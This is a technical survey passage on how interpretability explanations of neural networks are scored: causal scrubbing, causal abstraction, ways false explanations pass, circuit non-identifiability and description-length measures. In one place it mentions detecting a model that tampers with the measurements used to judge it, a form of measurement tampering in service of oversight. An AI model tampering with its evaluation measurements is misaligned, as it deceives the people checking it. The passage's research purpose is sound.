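An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and copies values from the positions where query and key match best. In the textbook account of induction, a head in an earlier layer marks each position with the token before it. The induction head's query is the current token, "urs". Its keys are the marks left by the earlier head, so the best match is the position just after the first "urs". Its values are the tokens themselves, so it copies the token at that position, "ley".

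Redwood Research tested this account on a language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. The test covered only predictions after tokens for which induction often helps. The model's loss on these predictions was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the researchers ran the model's two induction heads on unrelated text. They used the higher loss as the baseline, so the percentages are shares of a gap of only 0.053.

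Scrubbing only the values recovered 90% of the gap, only the keys 79%, and only the queries 51%. Scrubbing all three together recovered 35%. The researchers had asked some of the people behind the original work on induction heads to predict this last figure. Their guesses were roughly right, so they already expected the textbook account to be quite incomplete.

The researchers then amended the hypothesis step by step:

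- Heads in the first layer often attend partly to the current token, which changes its representation in a predictable way. Allowing for the average effect of this, and for similar attention to the previous token, raised the score to 62%.
- Allowing the queries and keys to depend on the last three tokens, so that the head can match longer patterns, raised it to 76%.
- Some first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token. Leaving three of these heads and the previous-token head unscrubbed in the queries and keys raised the score to 91%, but it also made the hypothesis vaguer, because it no longer included any claim about what those heads do.
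- To make it more specific again, the researchers replaced the claim about the queries. They proposed that the three heads act as though they attended only to the current token. This recovered 86%, the figure that Redwood Research gave in its summary.

A further amendment brought the total to 89%. The previous-token head sometimes attends to other tokens, for example after a curly quotation mark or the word "a", or when the current token is "to" or a full stop. The researchers used a few such rules to sort positions into typical and atypical, and swapped the head's attention only between positions of the same type. The published figures of 86% and 89% are both correct, but for different hypotheses.

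The percentage is more useful here than in the parenthesis result. All the hypotheses share a baseline and a dataset, so the rise from 35% to 86% is good evidence that the amendments describe something the model does. But the amendments also make the explanation much longer, and the score does not account for length. The researchers described even their final hypotheses as neither fully specific nor fully understandable to a person.

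### What a percentage is worth

A few months after publication, Shlegeris commented on the Redwood Research post that his biggest regret about the research was thinking he knew how to interpret its numbers. Experiments on induction and the parenthesis checker had produced scores such as 20% and 50%, and he no longer knew whether an explanation with such a score was basically wrong or mostly right with various minor factors missing. He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it had scored around 95%. He thought the lower-scoring explanations might already be good enough for work on AI alignment, or might be too incomplete to be worth anything.

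He proposed to settle the matter by using explanations for another task, such as finding inputs that fool the network or distinguishing between two mechanisms it might be using. Researchers could still search for explanations with high scrubbing scores, but they would judge the project by whether the explanations helped with that task. He compared this to training a language model to predict text and then judging it by what it can do.

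In a later review, he still called the method the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers, "by a pretty large margin". But he thought its main contribution was negative results about interpretability, which led Redwood to abandon the field within months. He had come to think that very faithful explanations were infeasible for anything beyond toy models, and that measuring faithfulness therefore mattered little. He recommended that people who work with model internals test their techniques on practical tasks instead, such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements used to judge it.

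He also suggested that few others had taken up the method because it is moderately annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad, which he thought they were. One person who replied agreed that low scores had discouraged people but said the method had a decent record on small models. He or she had scrubbed published explanations of networks trained on modular arithmetic and found that they held up quite well. Two other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles. These cases are evidence that good explanations can pass, so the low scores elsewhere are probably not just due to an impossibly harsh test. But the networks were tiny and had learned tasks with a known algorithm.

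The argument continued in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a written dialogue between Shlegeris, his Redwood colleague Ryan Greenblatt, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda and Oliver Habryka. They estimated that replacing an induction head with a simple program that does strict induction would recover 10% to 20% of the loss, with mean ablation as the baseline. Nanda had never claimed that such heads do only induction, and he took their existence as evidence that models contain structure people can understand.

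The Redwood side objected to any threshold near 50%. With mean ablation as the baseline, GPT-2 small recovers most of the loss that GPT-4 does, so an explanation could score well without covering anything that makes GPT-4 more capable. Greenblatt estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 that recovered less than 98% of the loss would perform only at the level of GPT-3.5, even with a baseline that predicts tokens from simple frequencies. He suggested a threshold of about 99% for large models. He also proposed converting the loss into the training compute needed to reach it, as Gao and colleagues later did for sparse autoencoders.

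Nanda doubted that explanations needed to be anywhere near 99% complete. He expected models to be large collections of heuristics that interact in messy ways. He also expected some of the lost performance to come from the ablation itself, for example when one head normally cancels part of another's output. He thought most of the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that matters for safety lies in a few crucial places, which an explanation might capture without a high overall score. The reply was that Nanda had no particular reason to blame the lost performance on the ablation rather than on important errors in the explanation.

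His best example was a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the probability of repeating certain tokens from earlier in the text. This account recovered 77% of the head's effect on ordinary text, and a more specific version recovered 30% to 40%. As far as he knew, the head's discoverers had found no cases where it was useful in any other way. This suggests that an explanation can be right about what a head is for and still get a low score for how it works. The Redwood side did not consider 30% to 40% a complete explanation. In a comment on the dialogue, Rohin Shah observed that circuit research doesn't reach 99% even for isolated behaviours while keeping the circuits meaningfully small.

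Greenblatt's calculation applies when the aim is to explain a whole model well enough to rule out hidden dangers, because even a small unexplained part could contain one. The calculation matters less to someone who wants to know what one head does, for whom 77% may be enough. So probably no single percentage makes an explanation good enough.

### Causal abstraction

Researchers at Stanford had independently developed a similar test, causal abstraction, which also compares a network with a simpler graph by swapping activations between inputs. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* dates an early version to 2020, when researchers used it to study how transformers handle negation and word meanings. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents the approach as a general theory of mechanistic interpretability that includes causal scrubbing.

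Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction differ mainly in which swaps the experimenter makes. Suppose the network that checks whether either of the first two numbers is above 3 gets the input (1, 2, 7), for which the answer is "false", and the experimenter wants to replace A's activation with its activation on (5, 0, 4). Causal scrubbing doesn't allow this swap, because A's answer changes from no to yes. In causal abstraction, the experimenter makes the same change in the interpretation, which then gives "true", and checks whether the network's output also changes to "true". *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (2023) calls this an interchange intervention. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of these interventions after which the network and the interpretation give the same output, whereas causal scrubbing compares average losses.

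Neither causal scrubbing nor causal abstraction is stricter in every case. Scrubbing makes separate copies of a component for each route to the output, so it can mix more inputs in one run and can expose errors that interchange interventions miss. But it never checks whether the interpretation computes the right answer. For example, an interpretation could have a node for every component of the network, with each node storing everything it receives. Two different inputs would never give any node the same value, so there would be nothing to swap, and the scrubbed loss would equal the original loss. This interpretation would recover 100% under causal scrubbing but fail under causal abstraction, because its last node contains a copy of the input where the network's answer should be.

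## How a false explanation can recover all the loss

An interpretation that stores everything it receives passes causal scrubbing because it leaves nothing to swap. False explanations can also pass when the experimenter makes many swaps, usually because the swaps help the network in some places as much as they hurt it in others. The clearest examples are small enough that a reader can work out exactly what goes wrong.

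### Errors that cancel

Suppose a network that should compute XOR on two bits has only learned to return the first bit. It is right on 00 and 10 and wrong on 01 and 11, so its mean error is 0.5. A researcher claims that it returns the second bit. Under this explanation, the experimenter may swap any two inputs with the same second bit. When the reference input is 00, the network runs half the time on 00 and returns 0, which is correct, and half the time on 10 and returns 1, which is wrong for 00. When the reference input is 01, it runs half the time on 01 and returns 0, which is wrong, and half the time on 11 and returns 1, which is correct for 01 by chance. The other two inputs work the same way, so each input has an average error of 0.5 and the mean error over the dataset is still 0.5.

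That network does no better than chance, but a much better one can have the same problem. Suppose each input consists of three digits from 0 to 9 and a fourth number that is either 1 or −1. The network should add up all four. It does so and then adds 2, which makes every answer too high by exactly 2. The false explanation is that it ignores the fourth number, so scrubbing replaces that number with a random one:

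- Half the time, the replacement equals the original, and the error is still 2.
- A quarter of the time, −1 replaces 1. The answer falls by 2, which cancels the offset, and the error is 0.
- A quarter of the time, 1 replaces −1. The answer rises by 2, and the error is 4.

The mean error is 2, the same as the network's. Shuffling the labels gives an error of about 6, so the explanation recovers (6 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 100% of the loss.

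Cancellation can happen only if the network makes errors. If the loss is zero on every input, no swap can improve it anywhere, and any harm will show up in the average. Cancellation also depends on the choice of loss. With squared error, the offset network's own loss is 4 and its scrubbed loss is (0 + 4 + 4 + 16) / 4 = 6, so the false explanation no longer recovers all the loss. But squared error doesn't always prevent the problem. A commenter on Redwood Research's appendix imagined a network that computes sin(x), tested on data for which the right answer is always 0. A scrubbed version that computed cos(x) would have the same mean squared error over a full cycle, even though it gave different answers almost everywhere.

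### Information the network never had

Scrubbing can also give a network information it could not have worked out. Redwood Research illustrates this with a guessing game. The network receives a number and is asked for the last bit of the number's hash, a scrambled version that looks random to anyone who can't compute it. In EASY mode, a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In HARD mode, a right answer earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" always scores 0.

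The network can't compute hashes. It does best by guessing in EASY mode, which earns 0.5 points on average, and outputting "I don't know" in HARD mode, where guessing would lose 5 points on average. If the two modes are equally common, this strategy averages 0.25 points.

The false explanation is that the network outputs its guess in EASY mode and the correct answer in HARD mode. Suppose the reference is a HARD input whose correct answer is 1. The experimenter may replace it with any input for which the explanation also gives 1. Half of these are HARD inputs, on which the network outputs "I don't know" and scores 0. The other half are EASY inputs on which its guess is 1. The experimenter scores that guess against the HARD reference, where 1 is correct and earns 10 points. The HARD average therefore rises from 0 to 5. The EASY average falls from 0.5 to 0.25, because half the replacements are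 now HARD inputs. Overall, the scrubbed network averages 2.625, more than ten times its real score.

The information comes from the experimenter's software, which has to use the correct answers to decide which swaps the explanation permits. A score this far above the original would look suspicious by itself, but if the explanation also left out parts of the network worth 2.375 points, the two errors would cancel and the explanation would appear to be exactly right.

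### Missing parts and lookalikes

Real language models contain parts that work against each other. In GPT-2 small, some heads raise the probability of the right name on the Mary-and-John task, and others, called negative name movers, lower it. Redwood Research suggests that a model may use such inhibitory parts because a rule of thumb doesn't always apply. On a dataset where the rule always applies, the inhibitory parts only hurt performance, and an explanation that leaves them out will overstate how much the rule contributes. Suppose one group of heads adds 3 points to the right name's score, a second group adds 1, and the inhibitory heads subtract 1, for a total of 3. An explanation that includes only the first group accounts for the whole total but leaves out the other two groups.

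Noise can produce a similar surplus. If two noise terms in a network are identical and each has a variance of 1, their sum has a variance of 4. If an explanation doesn't include the fact that they are identical, the experimenter can sample them independently, and the variance of the sum falls to 2. Under squared error, this halves the loss from the noise, so the explanation can omit something useful and still recover all the loss.

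Features that occur together in the data are a different problem, because the score is then exact but doesn't identify which feature the component detects. Suppose a component detects question marks, and a researcher says it detects sentences that begin with a question word. If every sentence in the dataset has both features or neither, the two descriptions permit the same swaps and get the same score. If the features agree on 99% of sentences, at most 2% of the swaps can change whether there is a question mark, so the wrong description lowers the score only a little. The only way to tell the descriptions apart is to add sentences that have one feature without the other, such as "Tell me who called?" and "What a day."

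Other explanations pass because they contain very little information about the network. Redwood Research points out that if a network never makes a mistake, its loss is always zero, so the rules for rewriting the graph let a researcher replace the entire computation with the number 0. This explanation gives the correct loss but doesn't describe how the network works. "It sorts the list" is a less extreme example, since it is true of both quicksort and mergesort. An explanation that matched quicksort's steps to parts of a network would fail if the network used mergesort.

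### Harsher tests

The simplest way to prevent cancellation is to compare losses on individual inputs before averaging. In the XOR example, the loss on 00 rises from 0 to 0.5 and the loss on 01 falls from 1 to 0.5, so the false explanation is easy to spot. Comparing outputs would work too. Redwood Research still chose averages, because an explanation judged input by input has to account for noise. Even a randomly initialised network that does nothing interesting would need a detailed explanation.

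An explanation can also match every output while omitting part of the network. In the discussion of the appendix, someone gave the example of a network that computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x) using three components. An explanation that includes only one of the positive components gives the right output for every x but omits the other two components.

Another remedy is to choose the most damaging swap that the explanation permits, instead of a random one. For the network that returns the first bit, the experimenter could always pick an input with the right second bit and the wrong answer, which would raise the mean error from 0.5 to 1. But one rare swap may make a mostly correct explanation look terrible. The worst case is also a poor measure of how wrong an explanation is.

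Redwood Research proposes using an adversary instead, and credits much of the idea to ARC. The adversary may add detail to the explanation, and the combined explanation permits a swap only if both the original and the addition permit it. If an addition changes the score a lot, the original left out something that matters. In the XOR example, the adversary could add that the first bit matters whenever the second bit is 1. The experimenter could then no longer swap 01 with 11, both of which the network gets wrong, and the mean error would rise to 0.75. The same attack doesn't work on the true explanation, because inputs with the same first bit already give the same output, so forbidding some of the swaps between them changes nothing. In the guessing game, the adversary would only have to add that the mode matters.

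| Example | Network's own result | After scrubbing | After the most damaging addition | After the worst permitted swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (mean error) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Sum with offset (mean error) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Guessing game (mean score) | 0.25 | 2.625 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The adversary can't expose the false explanation of the offset network, although Redwood Research expected it to handle all the counterexamples in Redwood's appendix. Even after a swap, the network's answer is never below the right one, so its mean error is its average answer minus the average right answer. Scrubbing leaves both averages unchanged because it draws each replacement as often as it occurs in the data, however detailed the explanation is. Choosing the worst swaps exposes the mistake, because the experimenter can then pick the value 1 more often than it normally occurs.

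Neither method helps with features that always occur together, or with an explanation that replaces a perfect network's loss with zero. A more basic problem is that the adversary's rewrite of the network's computation may not fit the original explanation's graph, which leaves no obvious way to combine the two. Redwood Research called this "a pretty bad problem" and reported that ARC had worked on essentially the same one for a while without solving it. Redwood also had no settled way to reward specific explanations, and expected that the explanations produced by such a contest would by default be impossible for people to understand.

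### Why a perfect checker is unlikely

Redwood Research had hoped to check explanations the way software such as Lean checks mathematical proofs. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, and no new fact can make a valid proof invalid. Explanations of networks seem to rely on what philosophers call defeasible reasoning, in which a new fact can overturn a reasonable conclusion. Someone who learns that a group of heads raises the right name's score may reasonably conclude that those heads account for the network's success. They have to withdraw that conclusion when they learn about the inhibitory heads, although everything they knew before is still true.

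Ignoring a correlation can make a network look better as well as worse, so a checker can't just scramble everything the explanation omits and see whether performance holds up. It would need to establish that no omitted correlation matters, alone or in combination with others. That is much harder than confirming that a correlation matters once someone has pointed it out. Redwood Research suspects, but has not proved, that rejecting every false explanation is NP-hard, which would make it at least as hard as a large class of search problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The adversary is its attempt at a weaker standard, under which an explanation stands until someone finds a detail that overturns it.

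### Many explanations that all pass

So far, each false explanation could be compared with a known true one. For real networks, nobody knows the true explanation in advance, and many candidates may have perfect scores. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. Méloux and colleagues asked whether explanations of networks are identifiable in this sense.

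In one of the researchers' small XOR networks, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 ways to label its neurons with logic gates consistent with their activations, which gives about 45,500 explanations in all. Starting from just two of the many formulas for XOR, the researchers found 159 ways to match them to neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

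Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

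These counts include explanations that put the same algorithm in different neurons, so they overstate the number of distinct algorithms. But preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows why this is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose a network makes two copies of its input and outputs "true" if either copy is true. One minimal explanation uses the first copy and another uses the second. The two are symmetric, so no general preference for simplicity can choose between them. Experiments that disable each copy alone and then both together would help, because they would show that either copy is enough, and the best explanation would then mention both.

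In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in GPT-2. They searched for a circuit that could do the Mary-and-John task on its own, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet both chose the right name every time. Twenty such circuits had an average accuracy of 99.6%, but only 11 connections appeared in all 20.

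Part of this variety comes from a lenient test, which a circuit passed if it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. With another search method, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6% of their connections when the search rewarded the right name, and 34% when it rewarded matching GPT-2's probabilities for every token. The main experiments also used zero ablation, so a circuit that works alone may not work the same way inside the intact model. Chen and colleagues argue that the alternative circuits are active in normal operation, not just as backups.

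*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that the circuits it studied were not functionally interchangeable, so it can matter which one a researcher reports. A false circuit can even score better than a mechanism known to be true. Geng and colleagues included ten artificial networks whose mechanisms were known because researchers had built them in. In one of these, under zero ablation, an altered circuit scored better than the true mechanism in 72% of comparisons. In those cases, the altered circuit reproduced the network's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the true mechanism did. Under resampling, such reversals were rare for that network and the differences were tiny.

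### Mappings that can fit anything

To use causal abstraction, researchers must find an algorithm's variables inside a network. A variable rarely corresponds to particular neurons, so they first re-express a layer's activations in new coordinates, using a reversible function called an alignment map. They then swap the coordinates assigned to one variable, convert the result back to activations, and run the rest of the network. Most studies use linear maps, which are essentially rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

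Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The theorem has five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Every layer's activations are different for different inputs, so no layer loses information.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
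- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers for the task.

The second and third conditions matter most. If a layer's activations identify the input, a complicated enough map can recover the input and carry out the algorithm's steps itself. It can then choose activations that make the later layers produce the desired output, so the match gives no information about the network's own method.

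In practice, the maps worked even on networks that could not do the task. One task was a yes-or-no question about two pairs of items: do the items match in both pairs or in neither? With the most complex map, a small network with random weights reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on this task. Sutter and colleagues then tried to match language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights, to a simple algorithm for the Mary-and-John task. Randomly initialised models of every size gave a perfect match. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect interchange intervention accuracy throughout training.

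*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a result of this kind from 2009. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent responses to emotion because they had not corrected for the number of statistical tests. The paper recommends also running every interpretability method on a randomised network, and reporting every explanation that fits. The random control would have caught the Pythia result, but it can't distinguish between two explanations that both fit the trained network and fail on the random one.

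Restricting the map to linear functions also helps. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained Pythia model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own progress. But they sometimes scored higher than the model, so even a linear map may learn some of the task. The restriction also assumes that networks store information linearly, and whether they do is one of the things researchers want to find out. Another check is to test the map on new names. The complex map failed on sentences with names that had not appeared in training, which suggests that it had memorised facts about particular names. It had worked on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test would have missed this.

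### When two explanations are the same

If many explanations pass, we need to know which of them really differ. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. With this definition, researchers can test whether two networks share an interpretation without first working out what it is.

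Their method makes variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which shouldn't change the interpretation. It then measures how well a linear function can convert one network's activations into another's. The score is near 1 if a network's variants resemble it no more closely than the other network does, and 0 if the variants are always closer.

To test the method, they wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sort the list and two count to find duplicates. They turned each program into 100 networks, all at least 96% accurate. Different sorting programs scored 0.43 on average with each other and 0.01 with the counting programs. The score therefore measured how much networks differed even when their outputs were nearly identical. On the Mary-and-John task, the average score between GPT-2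 and Pythia models was 0.13, compared with at least 0.73 within each family. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models.

Sun and Toneva also measure how vague an interpretation is by the greatest distance between any two of its implementations, which they call interpretive compression. A full copy of the weights has only one implementation, so its compression is zero. The interpretation "it gives these outputs" has the widest possible range of implementations. The measure depends on which alignment maps the researcher allows. If the researcher allows all of them, then by Sutter and colleagues' theorem almost any network implements almost any interpretation. The practical method also starts from a circuit that has already been found, usually by ablation. If that circuit omits an inhibitory head, the method may alter the head and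 treat the result as another implementation of the same interpretation.

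## Description length: counting the bits of an explanation

Loss recovered does not measure how long an explanation is. Redwood Research's account of induction heads, for example, scored better as it grew longer. Description length counts both the bits needed to state an explanation and the bits needed to correct whatever it gets wrong or leaves out. A researcher can always reduce the corrections by adding detail, but the total falls only if the detail shortens the corrections by more than it lengthens the explanation.

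### The two-part code

The measure comes from statistics, where the minimum description length principle treats finding a pattern in data as finding a way to compress it. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the example of three strings, each 10,000 bits long. One repeats 0001 throughout, so a one-line program can print it. Another records the tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program that prints it will almost certainly be about as long as the string itself. The last has about four times as many 0s as 1s but no other pattern. A good code represents an outcome of probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so the average cost per symbol is

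−(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2) = 0.72 bits,

and the whole string takes about 7,200 bits.

The simplest version of the principle uses a two-part code. For data D, the best hypothesis H is the one with the lowest total

L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the number needed to convey the data to someone who already knows the hypothesis. Suppose the data are 20 points on a graph and the hypotheses are curves. A straight line is cheap to state but leaves large errors to correct. A curve that passes through every point leaves no errors, but it has as many coefficients as there are points. A gentle curve with small errors often has the lowest total. ARC's surprise accounting applies a similar sum to claims about a network's behaviour.

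The two-part code penalises a lookup table heavily. For the networks that pick the largest of four numbers, a table has 16.8 million rows with a six-bit answer in each, which comes to about 100 million bits. The rule "give the largest number" takes one line of code, and listing the roughly 13,400 inputs on which a typical network breaks the rule adds about 400,000 bits. The table and the rule with its exceptions both match the network on every input, so a test that only compares outputs would rate them equally. Causal scrubbing doesn't penalise length either.

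But the two-part code doesn't penalise a copy of the network. At 16 bits each, the 8,320 weights take about 133,000 bits, and they also reproduce the network's mistakes. If the data are the network's outputs, the copy is a better description than the rule with its exceptions, although it tells a researcher nothing new. The choice of what to describe therefore matters, and researchers have tried to shorten descriptions of a network's activations, its weights, and its whole computation.

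### Activations

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, scored sparse autoencoders in bits. They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend. For each activation, the sender first sends a list of the active items and their coefficients. The sender then sends the SAE's decoder, which contains the dictionary and turns every list back into an approximate activation. Naming one item out of n takes log₂ n bits and stating its coefficient takes B bits, so an activation with k active items costs about

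k × (B + log₂ n).

This is an upper limit, because a better code would give shorter names to common items. The formula combines two quantities that researchers usually report separately, the number of active items and the size of the dictionary. A larger dictionary usually lets an SAE use fewer items for the same accuracy, but each item then has a longer name.

Ayonrinde and colleagues compared three ways to describe an activation in GPT-2, with seven bits for each number:

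| Description | Calculation | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| The 768 activations themselves | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| An SAE with 25,000 items, 65 of them active | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
| One item for every possible text of 128 tokens | 7 + 1,999 | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last description because it multiplies 7 by 1,999 instead of adding them as the formula requires. The SAE has the shortest description either way. The comparison favours the SAE somewhat, since its reconstruction captures only 93% of the variance in the activations and the other two descriptions are exact. A full two-part code would add the bits needed to correct the remaining error. Ayonrinde and colleagues instead choose between SAEs by setting a limit on the error and looking for the shortest description within it.

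They also leave out the bits needed to send the dictionary, because it is sent only once and its bits per token become negligible as the data grow. This is true for an ordinary SAE, but not for a dictionary that grows with the data. Suppose the dictionary contains every activation in a dataset of a billion. Only one item is active at a time, naming it takes 30 bits, and it needs no coefficient. The reconstruction is perfect, so loss recovered is 100%. At 30 bits per token, the description also looks almost fifty times shorter than the SAE's. But the dictionary only lists the activations and doesn't explain them.

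Description length penalises a lookup table, such as the billion-item dictionary, only if it includes the bits needed to state the table. Each item in that dictionary takes 5,376 bits to state and the sender uses it once, so the total is about 5,400 bits per token, slightly more than sending the activations directly. The SAE's 25,000 items take about 134 million bits in total, which adds only 0.13 bits per token.

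To test whether shorter descriptions are more meaningful, Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They varied the dictionary size and the number of active items while keeping the reconstruction error the same. They then rounded the coefficients as coarsely as they could without noticeably increasing the error, to about five bits each, and calculated the description length from how often each value occurred.

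SAEs with small dictionaries and many active items had long descriptions because there were many coefficients to record, and their items looked like small fragments of digits. SAEs with large dictionaries and few active items had long descriptions because naming each active item took many bits, and their items looked like whole digits from the training images. The SAE with the shortest description was between these extremes. Its items looked like pen strokes that could appear in several digits, which is how a person might describe the images. The result is encouraging, but it relies on a visual judgement about simple pictures, and the paper reports no such search on a language model.

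Minimising description length can also favour a different SAE from minimising the number of active items. Suppose two features, A and B, are each present in 10% of inputs and are independent, so both are present in 1%. An SAE with one item for each feature has an average of 0.20 active items and needs 0.938 bits per input to say which are present. If it instead has separate items for "A alone", "B alone" and "both", the average falls to 0.19, but the number of bits needed rises to 0.954. Researchers call this feature splitting, and training for few active items always favours it. Splitting shortens the description only when the features occur together often enough. If both were present in 8% of inputs, the three-item version would need only 0.685 bits.

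Hierarchies are another case where minimising active items doesn't minimise description length. Every bird is an animal, so an SAE that minimises active items will have one item for birds and another for all other animals. If 20% of inputs mention an animal and 5% mention a bird, encoding these two items takes 0.896 bits per input. Encoding whether there is an animal and then, only if there is, whether it is a bird takes 0.884 bits, but raises the average number of active items from 0.20 to 0.25.

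Besides a short description, Ayonrinde and colleagues require that a person can understand each item without knowing which others are active, because a large dictionary has far too many combinations to study. Their bit count covers the items and coefficients but not the explanation of what each item means.

### Weights

An SAE describes a network's activations, but not the computation that produces them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, tried to describe that computation with attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into components. Each component has a value for every weight in the network, and the components add up to the original weights. Each is meant to contain one mechanism, even if that mechanism extends over several layers. For example, one component might hold the fact that the sky is blue, and removing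 it should not change the network's output on inputs where the network doesn't use that fact.

The description length for an input depends on which components the network needs. A component is more complicated if its matrices have a higher rank, which is the number of independent directions in which a matrix acts. A rank-one matrix detects a single pattern in its input and writes a single pattern to its output. With C components, the cost of one input is the sum, over the components it needs, of

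log₂ C + α × (total rank of the component).

The log₂ C bits name the component, and each unit of its rank adds α bits. With 1,024 components, a name takes 10 bits. If the network always needs two rank-one components together, merging them saves 10 bits each time they are used. If an input needs only one of them, merging adds α unnecessary bits for the other. When the network needs the two components equally often, merging at α = 5 shortens the average description if more than half of the inputs that need one component also need the other. At α = 45, that share must be more than 90%.

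α therefore determines how finely the method divides the network. At zero, everything merges into a single component, which is the original network, while at very high values every component has rank one. Braun and colleagues leave the choice of α to the researcher, so the principle doesn't determine how many mechanisms a network has.

Neither the number of active components nor their rank changes smoothly, so training can't minimise them directly. Braun and colleagues use three losses instead:

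- The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between the network's weights and the sum of the components.
- The minimality loss measures how well a few components can do the network's work. For each batch of inputs, the method uses gradients to estimate which components affect the output most, runs the network with only those, and compares the result with the original output.
- The simplicity loss penalises a smooth substitute for the rank of the active components.

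The researchers tested the method on small networks for which they knew what the components should be. One network compressed five inputs into two hidden numbers and then reconstructed them. The method found a component for each input, with weights that pointed in almost exactly the right direction (a similarity of 0.998, where 1 is perfect) but were about 11% too small. A larger version, with 40 inputs and ten hidden numbers, gave similar results.

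Another network computed 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, so each neuron had to contribute to several functions. The method found a component for each function. When the researchers removed half the components but kept those needed for the input, the output changed only slightly, but the error grew much larger when they removed the needed ones too. Some components also computed part of another function, and components that combined two functions became more common when the researchers spread the neurons over two layers.

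The method worked only on toy models. It took a lot of compute, because each component can be as large as the network, and small changes to the training settings often led to the wrong answer. The researchers also built another network by hand, and said they had cherry-picked the decomposition they presented for it from many runs.

### From toy models to a language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a successor of this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. The newer method splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, which take much less storage than full components. A separate network, trained at the same time, estimates how important each piece is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a piece's importance is 0, the experimenter should be able to remove any amount of it without changing the output.

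Training minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

- the KL divergence from the original outputs when random amounts of the unimportant pieces are missing;
- the same divergence when an adversary chooses the amounts to do as much damage as possible;
- the total importance of all the pieces, which keeps the number of important ones low;
- an extra penalty on pieces that are important for many tokens;
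- the size of whatever remains when the pieces are subtracted from the original weights.

The extra penalty exists because rank can understate how much a piece does. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a theoretical network with 64 separate circuits, in which the weights of each group of eight circuits add up to a rank-one matrix. The network uses only one circuit at a time, so eight combined pieces would score as well as 64 separate ones on rank and on the number of important pieces, even though each combined piece would mix eight unrelated computations. The penalty is slightly higher for one piece that matters half the time than for two pieces that each matter a quarter of the time, which favors separating them. The researchers also justify the penalty in terms of bits, because an error in a piece does harm wherever the piece matters, so a frequently used piece needs more bits of precision to keep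 the total error low.

The adversary guards against a lookup table made of weights. Someone could invent a piece for every training example that gives the right output on that example alone, then add one more piece so the sum equals the original weights. Only one piece would be important for any example, and it would reproduce the output perfectly, but the pieces would have nothing to do with how the network works. This is the same trick as giving every activation its own dictionary item. The trick fails if the experimenter can restore any mixture of the supposedly unimportant pieces, because the pieces made for other examples would then disrupt the output.

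When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed the method from half to four times as many pieces as in their main experiment, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. They compared this with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. The transcoders used nearly all the items in their dictionaries, whether they had about 4,000 or about 32,000.

In the main experiment, about 10,000 pieces were in use, and an average of 205 were important for a given token. The quality of the reconstruction depended on what the experimenter did with the others. As well as the loss, the researchers reported how far through its own training the original model had been when it reached the same loss:

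| Pieces kept | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| The important pieces and random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

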